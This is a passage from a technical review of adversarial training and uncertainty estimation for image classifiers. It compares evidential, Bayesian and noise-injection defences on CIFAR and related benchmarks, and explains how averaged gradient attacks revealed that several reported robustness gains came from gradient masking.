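Either version avoids most of the loss attenuation that affects variance outputs, where predicting a wider spread can remove almost all of the correction. The gradient of the cross-entropy term with respect to $\log\alpha_y$ has size $1 - \alpha_y/S$. If a three-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.05, this size is 0.95. If the classifier then becomes completely uncertain and gives each class a probability of one third, the size is still 0.67.

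For the second loss, EV-AT starts from a random point within the budget and uses PGD to find the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, $\eta = \log\alpha$. It then trains the network to reduce the same change:

$$L = L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\eta, \eta^{\text{adv}})$$

$D$ is a modified Kullback–Leibler divergence from IKL-AT, a 2024 method that applies it to ordinary class scores. The structure resembles that of TRADES.

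The logarithm puts changes in evidence on a common scale. Halving the car's parameter lowers it by 2 in one example output and by 20 in the other, but lowers its logarithm by 0.69 in both.

Keeping the change small also limits how confident the classifier can be in an error caused by an attack. If no logarithm moves by more than $\rho$, the ratio between two class probabilities changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. Suppose the classifier gives a car twice the probability of a lorry on the clean image. With $\rho = 0.3$, the ratio can change by a factor of at most 1.82, so the car remains more likely. With $\rho = 0.5$, the factor can reach 2.72, so the lorry can become up to 1.36 times as likely as the car. The entropy would then be high, and a system could reject the answer.

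This protection is indirect because the alignment loss trains the network to give the same output on clean and attacked images, not to be more uncertain about attacked ones. If the network is confidently wrong about a clean image, alignment helps keep it confidently wrong about the attacked version. Training also can't guarantee a small $\rho$ on new images.

### Measuring accuracy and warnings together

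Sournac and colleagues evaluate their models as selective classifiers, which may reject an input when their uncertainty is high. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) uses the term selective risk for the usual measure of error, the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Generalized risk is the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts but misclassifies. If a classifier accepts 60% of inputs and gets 10% of those wrong, its selective risk is 10% and its generalized risk is 6%.

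AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), which proposed the measure, derives it from two simpler quantities:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last term depends only on accuracy and remains even when every wrong answer has higher uncertainty than every right one.

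AUGRC can therefore improve even if the warnings do not. A network with 40% accuracy whose uncertainty identifies every error has an AUGRC of 0.18. A network with 70% accuracy that is equally uncertain about everything has a better AUGRC of 0.15, although its uncertainty is useless. Judging the warnings requires a separate look at AUROC.

### The benchmark

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained two networks, the large WRN-34-10 and the smaller PreActResNet-18, with four kinds of data augmentation and used three random seeds for every combination. The main test was AutoAttack, with changes limited to 8 out of 255 pixel levels in the maximum norm.

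The table shows CIFAR-10 results for WRN-34-10 with basic augmentation. AUGRC and AUROC are multiplied by 100. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also makes small harmful changes to the network's weights during training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.11 | 51.63 | 2.79 | 12.32 | 97.5 |
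| Same, with AWP | 85.28 | 53.57 | 2.96 | 11.64 | 96.6 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 52.92 | 3.83 | 12.82 | 93.0 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.89 | 55.85 | 3.58 | 11.26 | 93.9 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97 | 50.35 | 3.67 | 14.03 | 93.2 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 56.18 | 3.48 | 11.27 | 93.2 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 55.38 | 2.20 | 10.70 | 97.0 |

IKL-AT is the most informative comparison because it uses the same divergence as EV-AT, and the supplement lists the same learning rate, weight perturbation and alignment weight for both. The main difference is that EV-AT outputs evidence and trains it with the evidential loss. With basic augmentation, this raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.8 points.

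The next table shows the change from IKL-AT to EV-AT in more settings. Each cell gives the change in points, first for clean accuracy and then for accuracy under attack. Cutout hides part of each training image, and AugMix blends several distorted copies of each image.

| Dataset and network | Basic | Cutout | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | +3.1 / −0.8 | +4.7 / +0.6 | +4.3 / +0.6 |
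| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | +4.1 / 0.0 | +5.1 / +0.7 | +4.8 / +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | +1.0 / −2.9 | +2.9 / −0.2 | +1.3 / −1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | +2.3 / −0.1 | +2.6 / +0.7 | +2.1 / +0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the evidential method recovers several points of clean accuracy with little or no loss of accuracy under attack. With Cutout, both accuracies rise, so the gain can't simply come from putting less weight on robustness. The results for the large network on CIFAR-100 are less convincing. With basic augmentation, EV-AT gained 1 point on clean images and lost 2.9 under attack, and a developer might get a similar trade-off by lowering IKL-AT's alignment weight. Sournac and colleagues also tested the smaller network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied images. There, EV-AT gained 3 points of clean accuracy and between 0.5 and 1 point under attack.

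There is little sign that gradient masking explains these results. On CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, was 3.3 points lower than under 100-step PGD for EV-AT and 3.2 points lower for IKL-AT.

### Does accuracy under attack bring better warnings?

Sournac and colleagues found that methods with higher accuracy under attack were often no better at ranking their errors. Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four augmentations, IKL-AT was 69.9% accurate and standard adversarial training was 68.1% accurate. But IKL-AT had a slightly worse AUGRC, 8.00 compared with 7.85. Since IKL-AT made fewer errors, its uncertainty estimates must have been worse at identifying them.

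Even good methods made many confident errors. With AugMix on CIFAR-10, a user who tolerates errors in 5% of accepted answers could accept only 26% of the answers that TRADES with AWP gave on attacked images, and 23% of those from IKL-AT.

The AUROC values under AutoAttack are probably too optimistic. EV-AT scored 97.0 on attacked images but only 85.7 on clean ones, which would mean that attacks made errors easier to recognise. A likely explanation is that AutoAttack's standard code returns an altered image only if the alteration turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and otherwise returns the original. All the correct answers then come from clean images, while most of the wrong ones come from attacked images. An uncertainty score can therefore get a high AUROC by telling clean images from attacked ones. A real attacker may also perturb images that the network still classifies correctly.

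PGD with 100 steps gives a more realistic test because it perturbs every image. These are the results for the same networks with basic augmentation:

| Method | AUROC, clean | AUROC, PGD | AUGRC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.8 | 77.7 | 15.92 |
| IKL-AT | 81.4 | 77.7 | 13.64 |
| EV-AT | 85.7 | 79.1 | 13.62 |

EV-AT no longer has a better AUGRC than IKL-AT under attack, though it still does on clean images. With Cutout, it did better under PGD as well (12.77 compared with 14.06). The ranking problem that Sournac and colleagues found in IKL-AT also looks different here. With basic augmentation, IKL-AT ranks errors worse than standard adversarial training on clean images but equally well under PGD.

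The choice of uncertainty score also affects the comparison. In the supplement, Sournac and colleagues re-evaluated all methods with entropy as the score. The other methods' figures for Cutout stayed the same, but EV-AT's AUGRC rose from 2.64 to 2.85 on clean images and from 12.77 to 13.14 under PGD. So the main results must have used a different score for EV-AT, although the paper defines EV-AT's uncertainty as entropy. If that score uses total evidence, this is the clearest sign in the benchmark that evidence contains useful information beyond the mean probabilities. The benefit is small, about 0.4 points of AUGRC under attack.

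When both methods used entropy as the score, EV-AT was only slightly ahead of TRADES with AWP under PGD (13.14 vs. 13.41 with Cutout, and 13.16 vs. 13.28 with AugMix). On the smaller network, even when EV-AT used its own score, standard adversarial training had a lower (better) average AUGRC on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with both Cutout and AutoAugment, a learned set of image transformations.

The paper and its supplement report results for AutoAttack and for PGD with 20 and 100 steps. All of these attacks target the label rather than the uncertainty, and EV-AT uses its evidence attack only for training. An attacker who looks for confident errors could make EV-AT's uncertainty much less reliable at flagging mistakes than these figures suggest.

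### Which parts of EV-AT matter

Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced parts of EV-AT one at a time, using WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with AugMix. The last two columns show averages of the results on clean images and under AutoAttack.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 86.88 | 56.15 | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the evidential loss | 83.89 | 55.23 | 69.56 | 7.88 |
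| No alignment loss | 39.25 | 0.96 | 20.11 | 37.67 |
| No weight perturbation | 86.95 | 49.97 | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| Alignment of $\alpha$ without the logarithm | 81.70 | 52.95 | 67.32 | 10.26 |
| Alignment of the mean probabilities | 91.66 | 37.63 | 64.64 | 10.43 |
| Training attack on the label | 87.62 | 54.89 | 71.26 | 6.38 |

Replacing the evidential loss with cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and accuracy under attack by 0.9 points. The evidential parts also helped mainly on clean images in the comparison between EV-AT and IKL-AT.

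The version without alignment is harder to interpret. Its 1% accuracy under attack is normal for a network without adversarial training, but its 39% clean accuracy is unusually low. Something must have gone wrong in training, perhaps because this version kept the weight perturbation. Alignment therefore accounts for only part of the fall in the average from 71.51 to 20.11, though some form of adversarial training is clearly necessary.

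Aligning the mean probabilities gave the highest clean accuracy in the table but poor accuracy under attack. Because the mean probabilities depend only on the Dirichlet parameters, the poor accuracy under attack doesn't show that the network needed a separate measure of total evidence. The logarithm may matter more. A fall in a class's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 is tiny on the probability scale, but on the logarithmic scale it is as large as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

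The special attack on evidence seems unimportant. When Sournac and colleagues trained with an ordinary attack on the label instead, average accuracy fell by only 0.25 points, and AUGRC improved from 6.67 to 6.38. They describe the evidence attack as a balance between the two measures.

Weight perturbation contributed more to accuracy under attack than the evidential loss did. When neither method used weight perturbation, EV-AT scored 49.97% under attack and standard adversarial training scored 52.17%, though EV-AT's clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. Comparing full EV-AT with standard adversarial training would therefore wrongly attribute the benefit of weight perturbation to the evidential loss.

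### A different evidential design

TRADES-EMFF (Wang et al., 2025) also predicts evidence but does worse under attack. It derives several sets of Dirichlet parameters from different features of the network and fuses them into one set. Like ordinary TRADES, it uses cross-entropy on clean images, and its training attack targets the class predictions. EV-AT instead applies both the clean loss and the training attack to a single Dirichlet output.

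Sournac and colleagues used the same learning rate and robustness weight for TRADES and TRADES-EMFF, with no weight perturbation in either. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, the results were:

| Augmentation | TRADES, clean / attacked | TRADES-EMFF, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.53 / 52.92 | 84.97 / 50.35 |
| Cutout | 85.63 / 53.28 | 87.04 / 51.81 |
| AutoAugment | 87.37 / 52.76 | 88.90 / 51.23 |

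TRADES-EMFF gained between 0.4 and 1.5 points on clean images and lost between 1.5 and 2.6 points under attack. With AugMix, it was more accurate under attack than TRADES, but the TRADES result varied by almost 8 points between seeds. Its warnings weren't clearly better either, since with basic augmentation its AUROC under AutoAttack was almost the same as TRADES's.

The two methods may differ in more than evidence. In Sournac and colleagues' timings, TRADES-EMFF took a third less time per epoch than TRADES and used less memory, which is odd for a method that adds components. Their results also give little indication of how well TRADES-EMFF would perform with weight perturbation, but they suggest that adding a Dirichlet distribution doesn't by itself improve robustness.

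### Learning when to reject

A classifier can decline uncertain inputs using ordinary confidence scores, without predicting a Dirichlet distribution. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) reports experiments with this approach in which the attacker searched for the most confident adversarial example near each image. Adversarially trained models that rejected low-confidence answers accepted a significantly smaller share of these examples and still accepted most natural images.

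Later methods trained the network to be less confident on attacked images. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) trained classifiers with Dirichlet outputs to predict the right class on attacked images, but with higher uncertainty than on clean ones. The target parameters might be 100, 1 and 1 for a clean image of a car and 10, 1 and 1 for an attacked one. Car is by far the most likely class under both targets, but the second set of parameters sums to about an eighth as much, which represents higher uncertainty. EV-AT's alignment loss would penalise any such difference between the parameters for the two images.

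*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) describes a method that lowers confidence on attacked images so that a system can reject them. Training used only maximum-norm attacks, but the method also improved robustness to larger perturbations, attacks using other norms and corrupted images. It might therefore help with unseen attacks like the one in Li and colleagues' test. Clean accuracy was also higher than with ordinary adversarial training. The evaluation was demanding, with seven attacks that directly maximised confidence, up to 5,000 iterations and up to 50 random restarts. However, the method's robustness figures aren't comparable with EV-AT's accuracy under attack, because they depend on a confidence threshold for rejecting inputs.

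A network can also learn when to reject an input separately from how to classify it. *ATRO* (2020) trains one function to classify and another to reject, and the training attack targets both. The training objective includes a penalty for accepted errors and a fixed penalty for rejections. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.3 for a rejection, rejecting is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 30%. A separate function can learn to reject inputs that a simple confidence threshold would accept.

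*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) proposes a compromise called rectified rejection. The network multiplies its ordinary confidence by an auxiliary output between 0 and 1 to get a corrected confidence. Training pushes this corrected confidence towards the probability that the network gives to the true class. Suppose the network classifies a lorry as a car with a confidence of 0.9 and gives the lorry class a probability of 0.09. The auxiliary output should then be 0.1, which lowers the corrected confidence to 0.09. If the object is a car, the auxiliary output should be 1. The network learns both outputs on attacked images and needs the true class only during training.

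A rejection function gives an attacker another target. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) tested rectified rejection with attacks designed for it. One attack tries to raise both the probability of a wrong class and the corrected confidence, so that the system accepts the error. Another lowers the corrected confidence so that the system rejects an input it should accept.

Rectified rejection could also help with false boxes, which TUQCP's uncertainty loss ignores. A false box still has a correct class, background, so a detector could use that label to train either an auxiliary output or an evidential class branch to flag them. Sournac and colleagues tested EV-AT only on classification and name object detection as future work.

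## Do random weights and learned noise add robustness?

TUQCP's uncertainty head and an evidential classifier always give the same output for the same input. Other designs make the network itself random, so that its output varies from run to run, and treat the variation as a sign of uncertainty. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers combined three such designs with adversarial training and reported gains of 7 to 14 points in accuracy under attack in their main results. When other researchers later re-tested two of the three with attacks that average over the randomness, the gains disappeared.

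### A distribution for every weight

*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) replaces every weight in an image classifier with a normal distribution that has its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The network therefore stores two numbers per weight instead of one, and it draws a new value for every weight each time it runs.

Bayesian training starts from a prior, which is a distribution over weights chosen before training, and looks for the posterior, the distribution over weights that are still plausible given the training data. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so Liu and colleagues used variational inference, which finds the best approximation $q$ within a simple family. Adv-BNN places the attack inside the usual variational objective:

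$$\max_{\mu,\sigma}\; \sum_i \min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\big] \;-\; \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the correct label on the most damaging version of each image, averaged over the random weights. The second term penalises distance from the prior $p(w)$. In each training step, the developer runs PGD, drawing new weights at every attack step, then draws weights once more and uses the attacked images to update the weights' means and standard deviations.

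Random weights cause errors, so the first term alone would tend to shrink the randomness towards zero, but the penalty prevents this. For a weight whose mean matches the prior's, the penalty is 0 if the standard deviation also matches, 1.8 if it is ten times smaller, and 4.1 if it is a hundred times smaller. Liu and colleagues multiply the penalty by a factor of at most 1, because the full penalty can be too large for small datasets or big networks. They note that a smaller factor can recover lost clean accuracy.

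To classify an image, Adv-BNN averages the class probabilities over $m$ draws of the weights:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} p(y\mid x,w_k)$$

In Liu and colleagues' test, 10 to 20 draws were enough.

The draws also provide an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If one draw gives a car a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each draw alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 comes from disagreement between them. If both draws gave 0.5, the total entropy would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement.

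### Noise with a learned strength

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI), kept ordinary weights and added noise to them during both training and testing:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_v^2)$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the weights in a layer, and $\alpha$ is the layer's learned noise scale. $\alpha$ starts at 0.25, so the noise is initially a quarter as large as the spread of the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ is the sum of $\eta_i \,\partial L/\partial \tilde v_i$ over the layer. Training therefore raises $\alpha$ when the sampled noise moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss, and lowers $\alpha$ otherwise.

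Noise mostly does harm on clean images. When Rakin and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 without attacks, the noise scale $\alpha$ fell below 0.01 in every layer. For adversarial training, they exempted $\alpha$ from weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, and trained on an equal mix of the clean and attacked losses. They also kept the noise on while computing the training attack. When they left it out of the attack, most of the scales fell close to zero again, one grew to 5.9, and the network reached 71% accuracy on clean images and 18% under attack. With noise in the attack, accuracy was 84.9% on clean images and 45.9% under attack, although 12 of the 20 layers still ended with a scale below 0.01.

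PGD fits its perturbation to the noise sampled during the attack, so drawing new noise makes the perturbation less effective and lowers the training loss. Training on attacked examples could therefore favour noise because it weakens this particular attack, even if a better attack would still succeed.

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, argued that PNI's noise still fades too much during training. They add noise to the feature maps after each convolution, with a separate scale $\theta$ for every element. Training alternates between updating the network's weights with the noise scales fixed and updating the scales with the weights fixed. The loss includes a term that rewards noise:

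$$L + \gamma\, g(\theta), \qquad g(\theta) = -\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}$$

The derivative of $g$ is $-1/(2\tau\sqrt\theta)$, so the upward push on $\theta$ grows as the noise shrinks, and is five times as strong at $\theta = 0.01$ as at $\theta = 0.25$. The divisor $\tau$ follows a harmonic series. If it is the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ up to the current epoch (one pass through the training data), it reaches 5.2 after 100 epochs, which weakens the push by the same factor. Learn2Perturb also resets any scale that falls below a fixed minimum to that minimum.

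The developer therefore partly decides how much noise remains by setting $\gamma$ and the minimum. In both methods, the learned scale is also the same for every image so, unlike TUQCP's predicted spread, it doesn't indicate how uncertain the network is about a particular input; only the variation between runs can do that.

A network must be trained with noise to tolerate it at test time. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02, added at test time alone, reduced a network to random guessing. Training with noise restored its clean accuracy. Raising the noise to 0.07 improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

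### The original results

All three groups compared their method with adversarial training on the same network. Each table cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD. The attack budget was 0.035 for Adv-BNN and 8/255, or about 0.031, for the others. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images.

| Method | Data and network | Adversarial training alone | With randomness |
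|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | CIFAR-10, VGG | 80.3 / 31.1 | 79.7 / 45.4 |
| Adv-BNN | STL-10, smaller network | 63.2 / 27.4 | 59.9 / 37.6 |
| PNI | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 83.8 / 39.1 | 84.9 / 45.9 |
| Learn2Perturb | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 83.8 / 39.1 | 83.6 / 51.1 |
| Learn2Perturb | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.5 / 43.9 | 85.3 / 56.1 |

These results would be excellent if they were real, since accuracy under attack rises by up to 14 points with little or no loss of clean accuracy. But PNI gained 7.7 points on a 44-layer network and only 1.4 on a 32-layer one.

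Rakin and colleagues also tested PNI with the noise switched off. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under attack fell from 45.9% to 31.5%, below the 39.1% of adversarial training alone. The whole gain therefore depended on noise at test time. Rakin and colleagues concluded that the gain didn't come mainly from the noise interfering with PGD, because PNI passed a five-item checklist for gradient masking and stayed ahead of adversarial training when they gave PGD 100 steps.

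But one of Jeddi and colleagues' own tests suggests that random noise can make Learn2Perturb look more robust than it is. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The attack succeeded on every image against ordinary adversarial training, but Learn2Perturb still classified 83.6% correctly, nearly its clean accuracy. Because the attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation, harmful inputs must exist for almost every image. The attack probably stopped just past the decision boundary for the noise it had drawn, and the next draw moved the boundary. When Jeddi and colleagues made the attack aim for a larger margin, Learn2Perturb's accuracy fell to 34.8%.

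### Why one draw misleads the attacker

A random network's final answer depends on its average prediction across random draws, but each PGD step in these tests used the gradient from only one draw. In an invented example, a network has three equally likely sets of weights, A, B and C, and reports a car if the average probability is above 0.5. The attacker wants the network to miss the car and can raise or lower one input value by up to the budget.

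| Weights | Probability of a car, unaltered | Value lowered | Value raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Lowering the value works because it reduces the average probability to 0.45. But two thirds of the time, the attacker draws B or C, where raising the value reduces the probability. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the larger effect under A doesn't make the step any larger. On average, PGD takes two steps up for every step down and ends near the upper limit, where the network is more confident about the car than it was before the attack.

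In the example, more steps don't help because the attack drifts in the wrong direction, yet accuracy would still level off. This undermines an argument that Liu and colleagues and Rakin and colleagues both relied on. Liu and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps and Rakin and colleagues for up to 100, and both took the leveling off of accuracy as evidence that the attack was strong enough.

The remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradients from many draws at every step before taking the sign. In the example, the average gradient points down and the attack succeeds.

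An attack that averages the gradients can still be too weak, since it maximises the average loss rather than the loss of the average prediction. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9 under three sets of weights, and another gives it 0.4 under all three. The average cross-entropy loss is 2.37 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the attacker would choose the first. But the true class's average probability is then 0.60, and the network still gets the right answer. The second perturbation lowers that average to 0.40 and fools the network. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the predictions before computing the loss.

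### What averaged attacks found

*Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) re-tested Liu and colleagues' published model on STL-10 with averaged gradients. It didn't repeat the test on CIFAR-10 because of problems in the published code. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) trained PNI on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large image dataset, and averaged 25 gradients per step.

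| Test | Defence | Clean | Ordinary PGD | Averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, budget 0.035 | Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | Same |
| STL-10, budget 0.035 | Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| STL-10, budget 0.035 | Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 |
| ImageNet classes, budget 4/255 | Adversarial training | 78.1 | 50.9 | Same |
| ImageNet classes, budget 4/255 | PNI on weights | 82.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 |

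Averaging doesn't change the attack on a network without randomness. Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN's 7-point lead over adversarial training disappeared, and PNI's lead of almost 10 points became a deficit of 6. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 versions of PNI, with different placements of the noise, two budgets and two kinds of network. Every version beat adversarial training under ordinary PGD and lost to it under averaged PGD. They concluded that the checklist PNI had passed can't rule out gradient masking.

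Both random networks had higher clean accuracy than their baselines, by 6.0 points for Adv-BNN and 3.9 for PNI. This is probably because randomness also weakened the attack used in training, so the networks were trained against weaker attacks than their developers intended. Zimmermann's third network, an Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks, supports this explanation. Clean accuracy fell to 53.2% and accuracy under the averaged attack rose slightly to 31.2%, both within a point of ordinary adversarial training.

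Adv-BNN may still offer a slightly better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 63.2% clean accuracy and 27.4% under attack, while Zimmermann's retuned version had 53.9% and 30.6%. Linear interpolation between these two results gives 28.5% under attack at Adv-BNN's clean accuracy of 59.9%, and Adv-BNN achieved 30.3%. This advantage of less than 2 percentage points could easily come from tuning, especially as the two baselines were attacked with different settings. It could also come from averaging 40 predictions per image, which Zimmermann did only for the Bayesian networks.

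The evidence for Learn2Perturb is harder to dismiss. Jeddi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an attack that averages over 80 random draws per step. Accuracy was 53.3% for Learn2Perturb, 51.2% for Adv-BNN and 48.7% for PNI. If these figures are for ResNet-18, as the similar scores under ordinary PGD suggest, Learn2Perturb scored only 2.7 points lower than under ordinary PGD and stayed more than 9 points ahead of adversarial training.

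But the same test puts PNI almost 5 points ahead of adversarial training, whereas Popovic and colleagues found it behind. The two studies used different datasets and attacks. Jeddi and colleagues' standard PGD took seven steps, while Popovic and colleagues used ten steps and kept the most damaging of five random starts. Jeddi and colleagues' comparison of network sizes also contains apparent copying errors. It lists exactly 54.62% accuracy under PGD for three different networks with both Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb. For one of those Adv-BNN networks, this would mean a single-step attack did more damage than PGD. Learn2Perturb needs an independent test with more attack steps, several restarts and a loss computed on the average prediction before its gain is credible.

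### Bayesian networks without adversarial training

Liu and colleagues found that a Bayesian network on its own gained no robustness, but other researchers claimed that it did. Feng and colleagues tested this claim with networks trained only on clean images. They used four methods of approximating the posterior:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the exact posterior as the number of draws grows. Researchers regard it as the gold standard, but it is too slow for large networks, so Feng and colleagues used it only on a network with about 100,000 weights.
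- Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with dropout.
- Parameter-space variational inference learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, as Adv-BNN does.
- Function-space variational inference chooses the distribution by the functions the network computes rather than by its individual weights.

The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and 40 steps of PGD, both aimed at the average prediction of 10 draws. The table shows accuracy for a small convolutional network on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

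| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 94.1 | 4.2 |
| Parameter-space inference | 99.2 | 0.6 | 94.8 | 5.3 |
| Function-space inference | 99.3 | 0.6 | 93.5 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 1.1 | 93.5 | 4.7 |

The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary ones. Even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior better, did as badly as the rest.

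Feng and colleagues then examined the published code behind earlier claims. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) had reported 97% accuracy under PGD for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST. Their attack averaged gradients instead of predictions, and the network's scores were so large that rounding reduced many gradients to zero. The code also applied softmax twice. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and with ten classes, a second application turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which flattens the differences the attack relies on. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, accuracy under PGD fell from 97% to 2.2%. For parameter-space inference, it fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.1%.

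In another defence, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a penalty to Bayesian training. They tested it by attacking only one random draw, with a PGD step size of at least 10,000, so every step jumped to the edge of the budget. When the attack used a normal step size and targeted the average prediction, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.16 fell from 11.4% to 4.2%.

Smith and Gal (2018) claimed that Monte Carlo dropout could detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs, but their code applied softmax twice. It also processed clean, attacked and noisy images in separate batches while a normalisation layer was still using each batch's statistics, which could reveal which group an image belonged to. Finally, it clipped the noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1 when their scale ran to 255, removing most of their content. In the corrected test, detection was no better than chance.

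Feng and colleagues ran their own detection test on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The network rejected its most uncertain answers, and they averaged its accuracy over all rejection rates. Perfect detection would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and rejecting every clean image first 12.5%. They also built an attack called PGD+, which uses 40 steps to cause a wrong answer and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored 20–23% under ordinary PGD, so the networks were more certain about attacked images than clean ones, even though ordinary PGD doesn't target uncertainty. Under PGD+, the scores stayed at about 20%.

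Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was a partial exception. On MNIST it scored 63% under PGD and 60% under PGD+, better than random rejection, but on FashionMNIST it fell to 48% and 41%. A more accurate posterior may therefore keep uncertainty somewhat useful as a warning on easy images, even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Training a Bayesian network on attacks

Feng and colleagues' experiments refute the claim that Bayesian networks are robust by themselves. None of the networks the researchers trained used adversarial training, so the experiments don't show that combining it with a Bayesian network is useless.

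In an appendix reviewing earlier work on the combination, they accept Zimmermann's criticism of Adv-BNN and add that any remaining robustness might come entirely from the adversarial training. They also found the double softmax and averaged gradients in code by Wicker and colleagues (2021), who trained Bayesian networks with a certified form of robustness. On FashionMNIST, these errors raised the measured accuracy under attack of a network based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from about 6% to 40%.

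Feng and colleagues also object to the theory behind Adv-BNN. Variational inference approximates the posterior for a fixed set of training data, but Adv-BNN replaces those data with attacked images that change as the network changes. The result no longer approximates the original posterior, so the usual justification for treating its spread as a measure of the uncertainty remaining after training no longer applies. The spread might still work as a warning in practice, but Feng and colleagues point out that the studies they reviewed measured only accuracy under attack, not whether the uncertainty was useful.

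Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, proposed a different way to combine adversarial training with Bayesian learning. They argue that adversarial training of a Bayesian network can cause mode collapse. Several quite different sets of weights may fit the training data well, but after mode collapse, all the sampled weights are close to just one of those sets. The sampled networks then make similar mistakes, so averaging their predictions adds little.

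*Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* keeps the weight draws diverse and adds an objective based on information gain, which pushes the network to learn the same information from clean and attacked images. The paper claims up to 20% better robustness than adversarial training and Adv-BNN under PGD with a budget of 0.035, on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Given what happened to Adv-BNN, this gain needs to be confirmed with an attack on the average prediction.

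Doan and colleagues' use of information gain may also make attacks harder to flag. In Bayesian statistics, information gain usually means how much an input's label would reveal about the weights, which is the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between draws of the weights. If their objective makes this quantity equal on clean and attacked images, training removes a difference that could be used to flag attacks. EV-AT's alignment loss has a similar effect on evidence.

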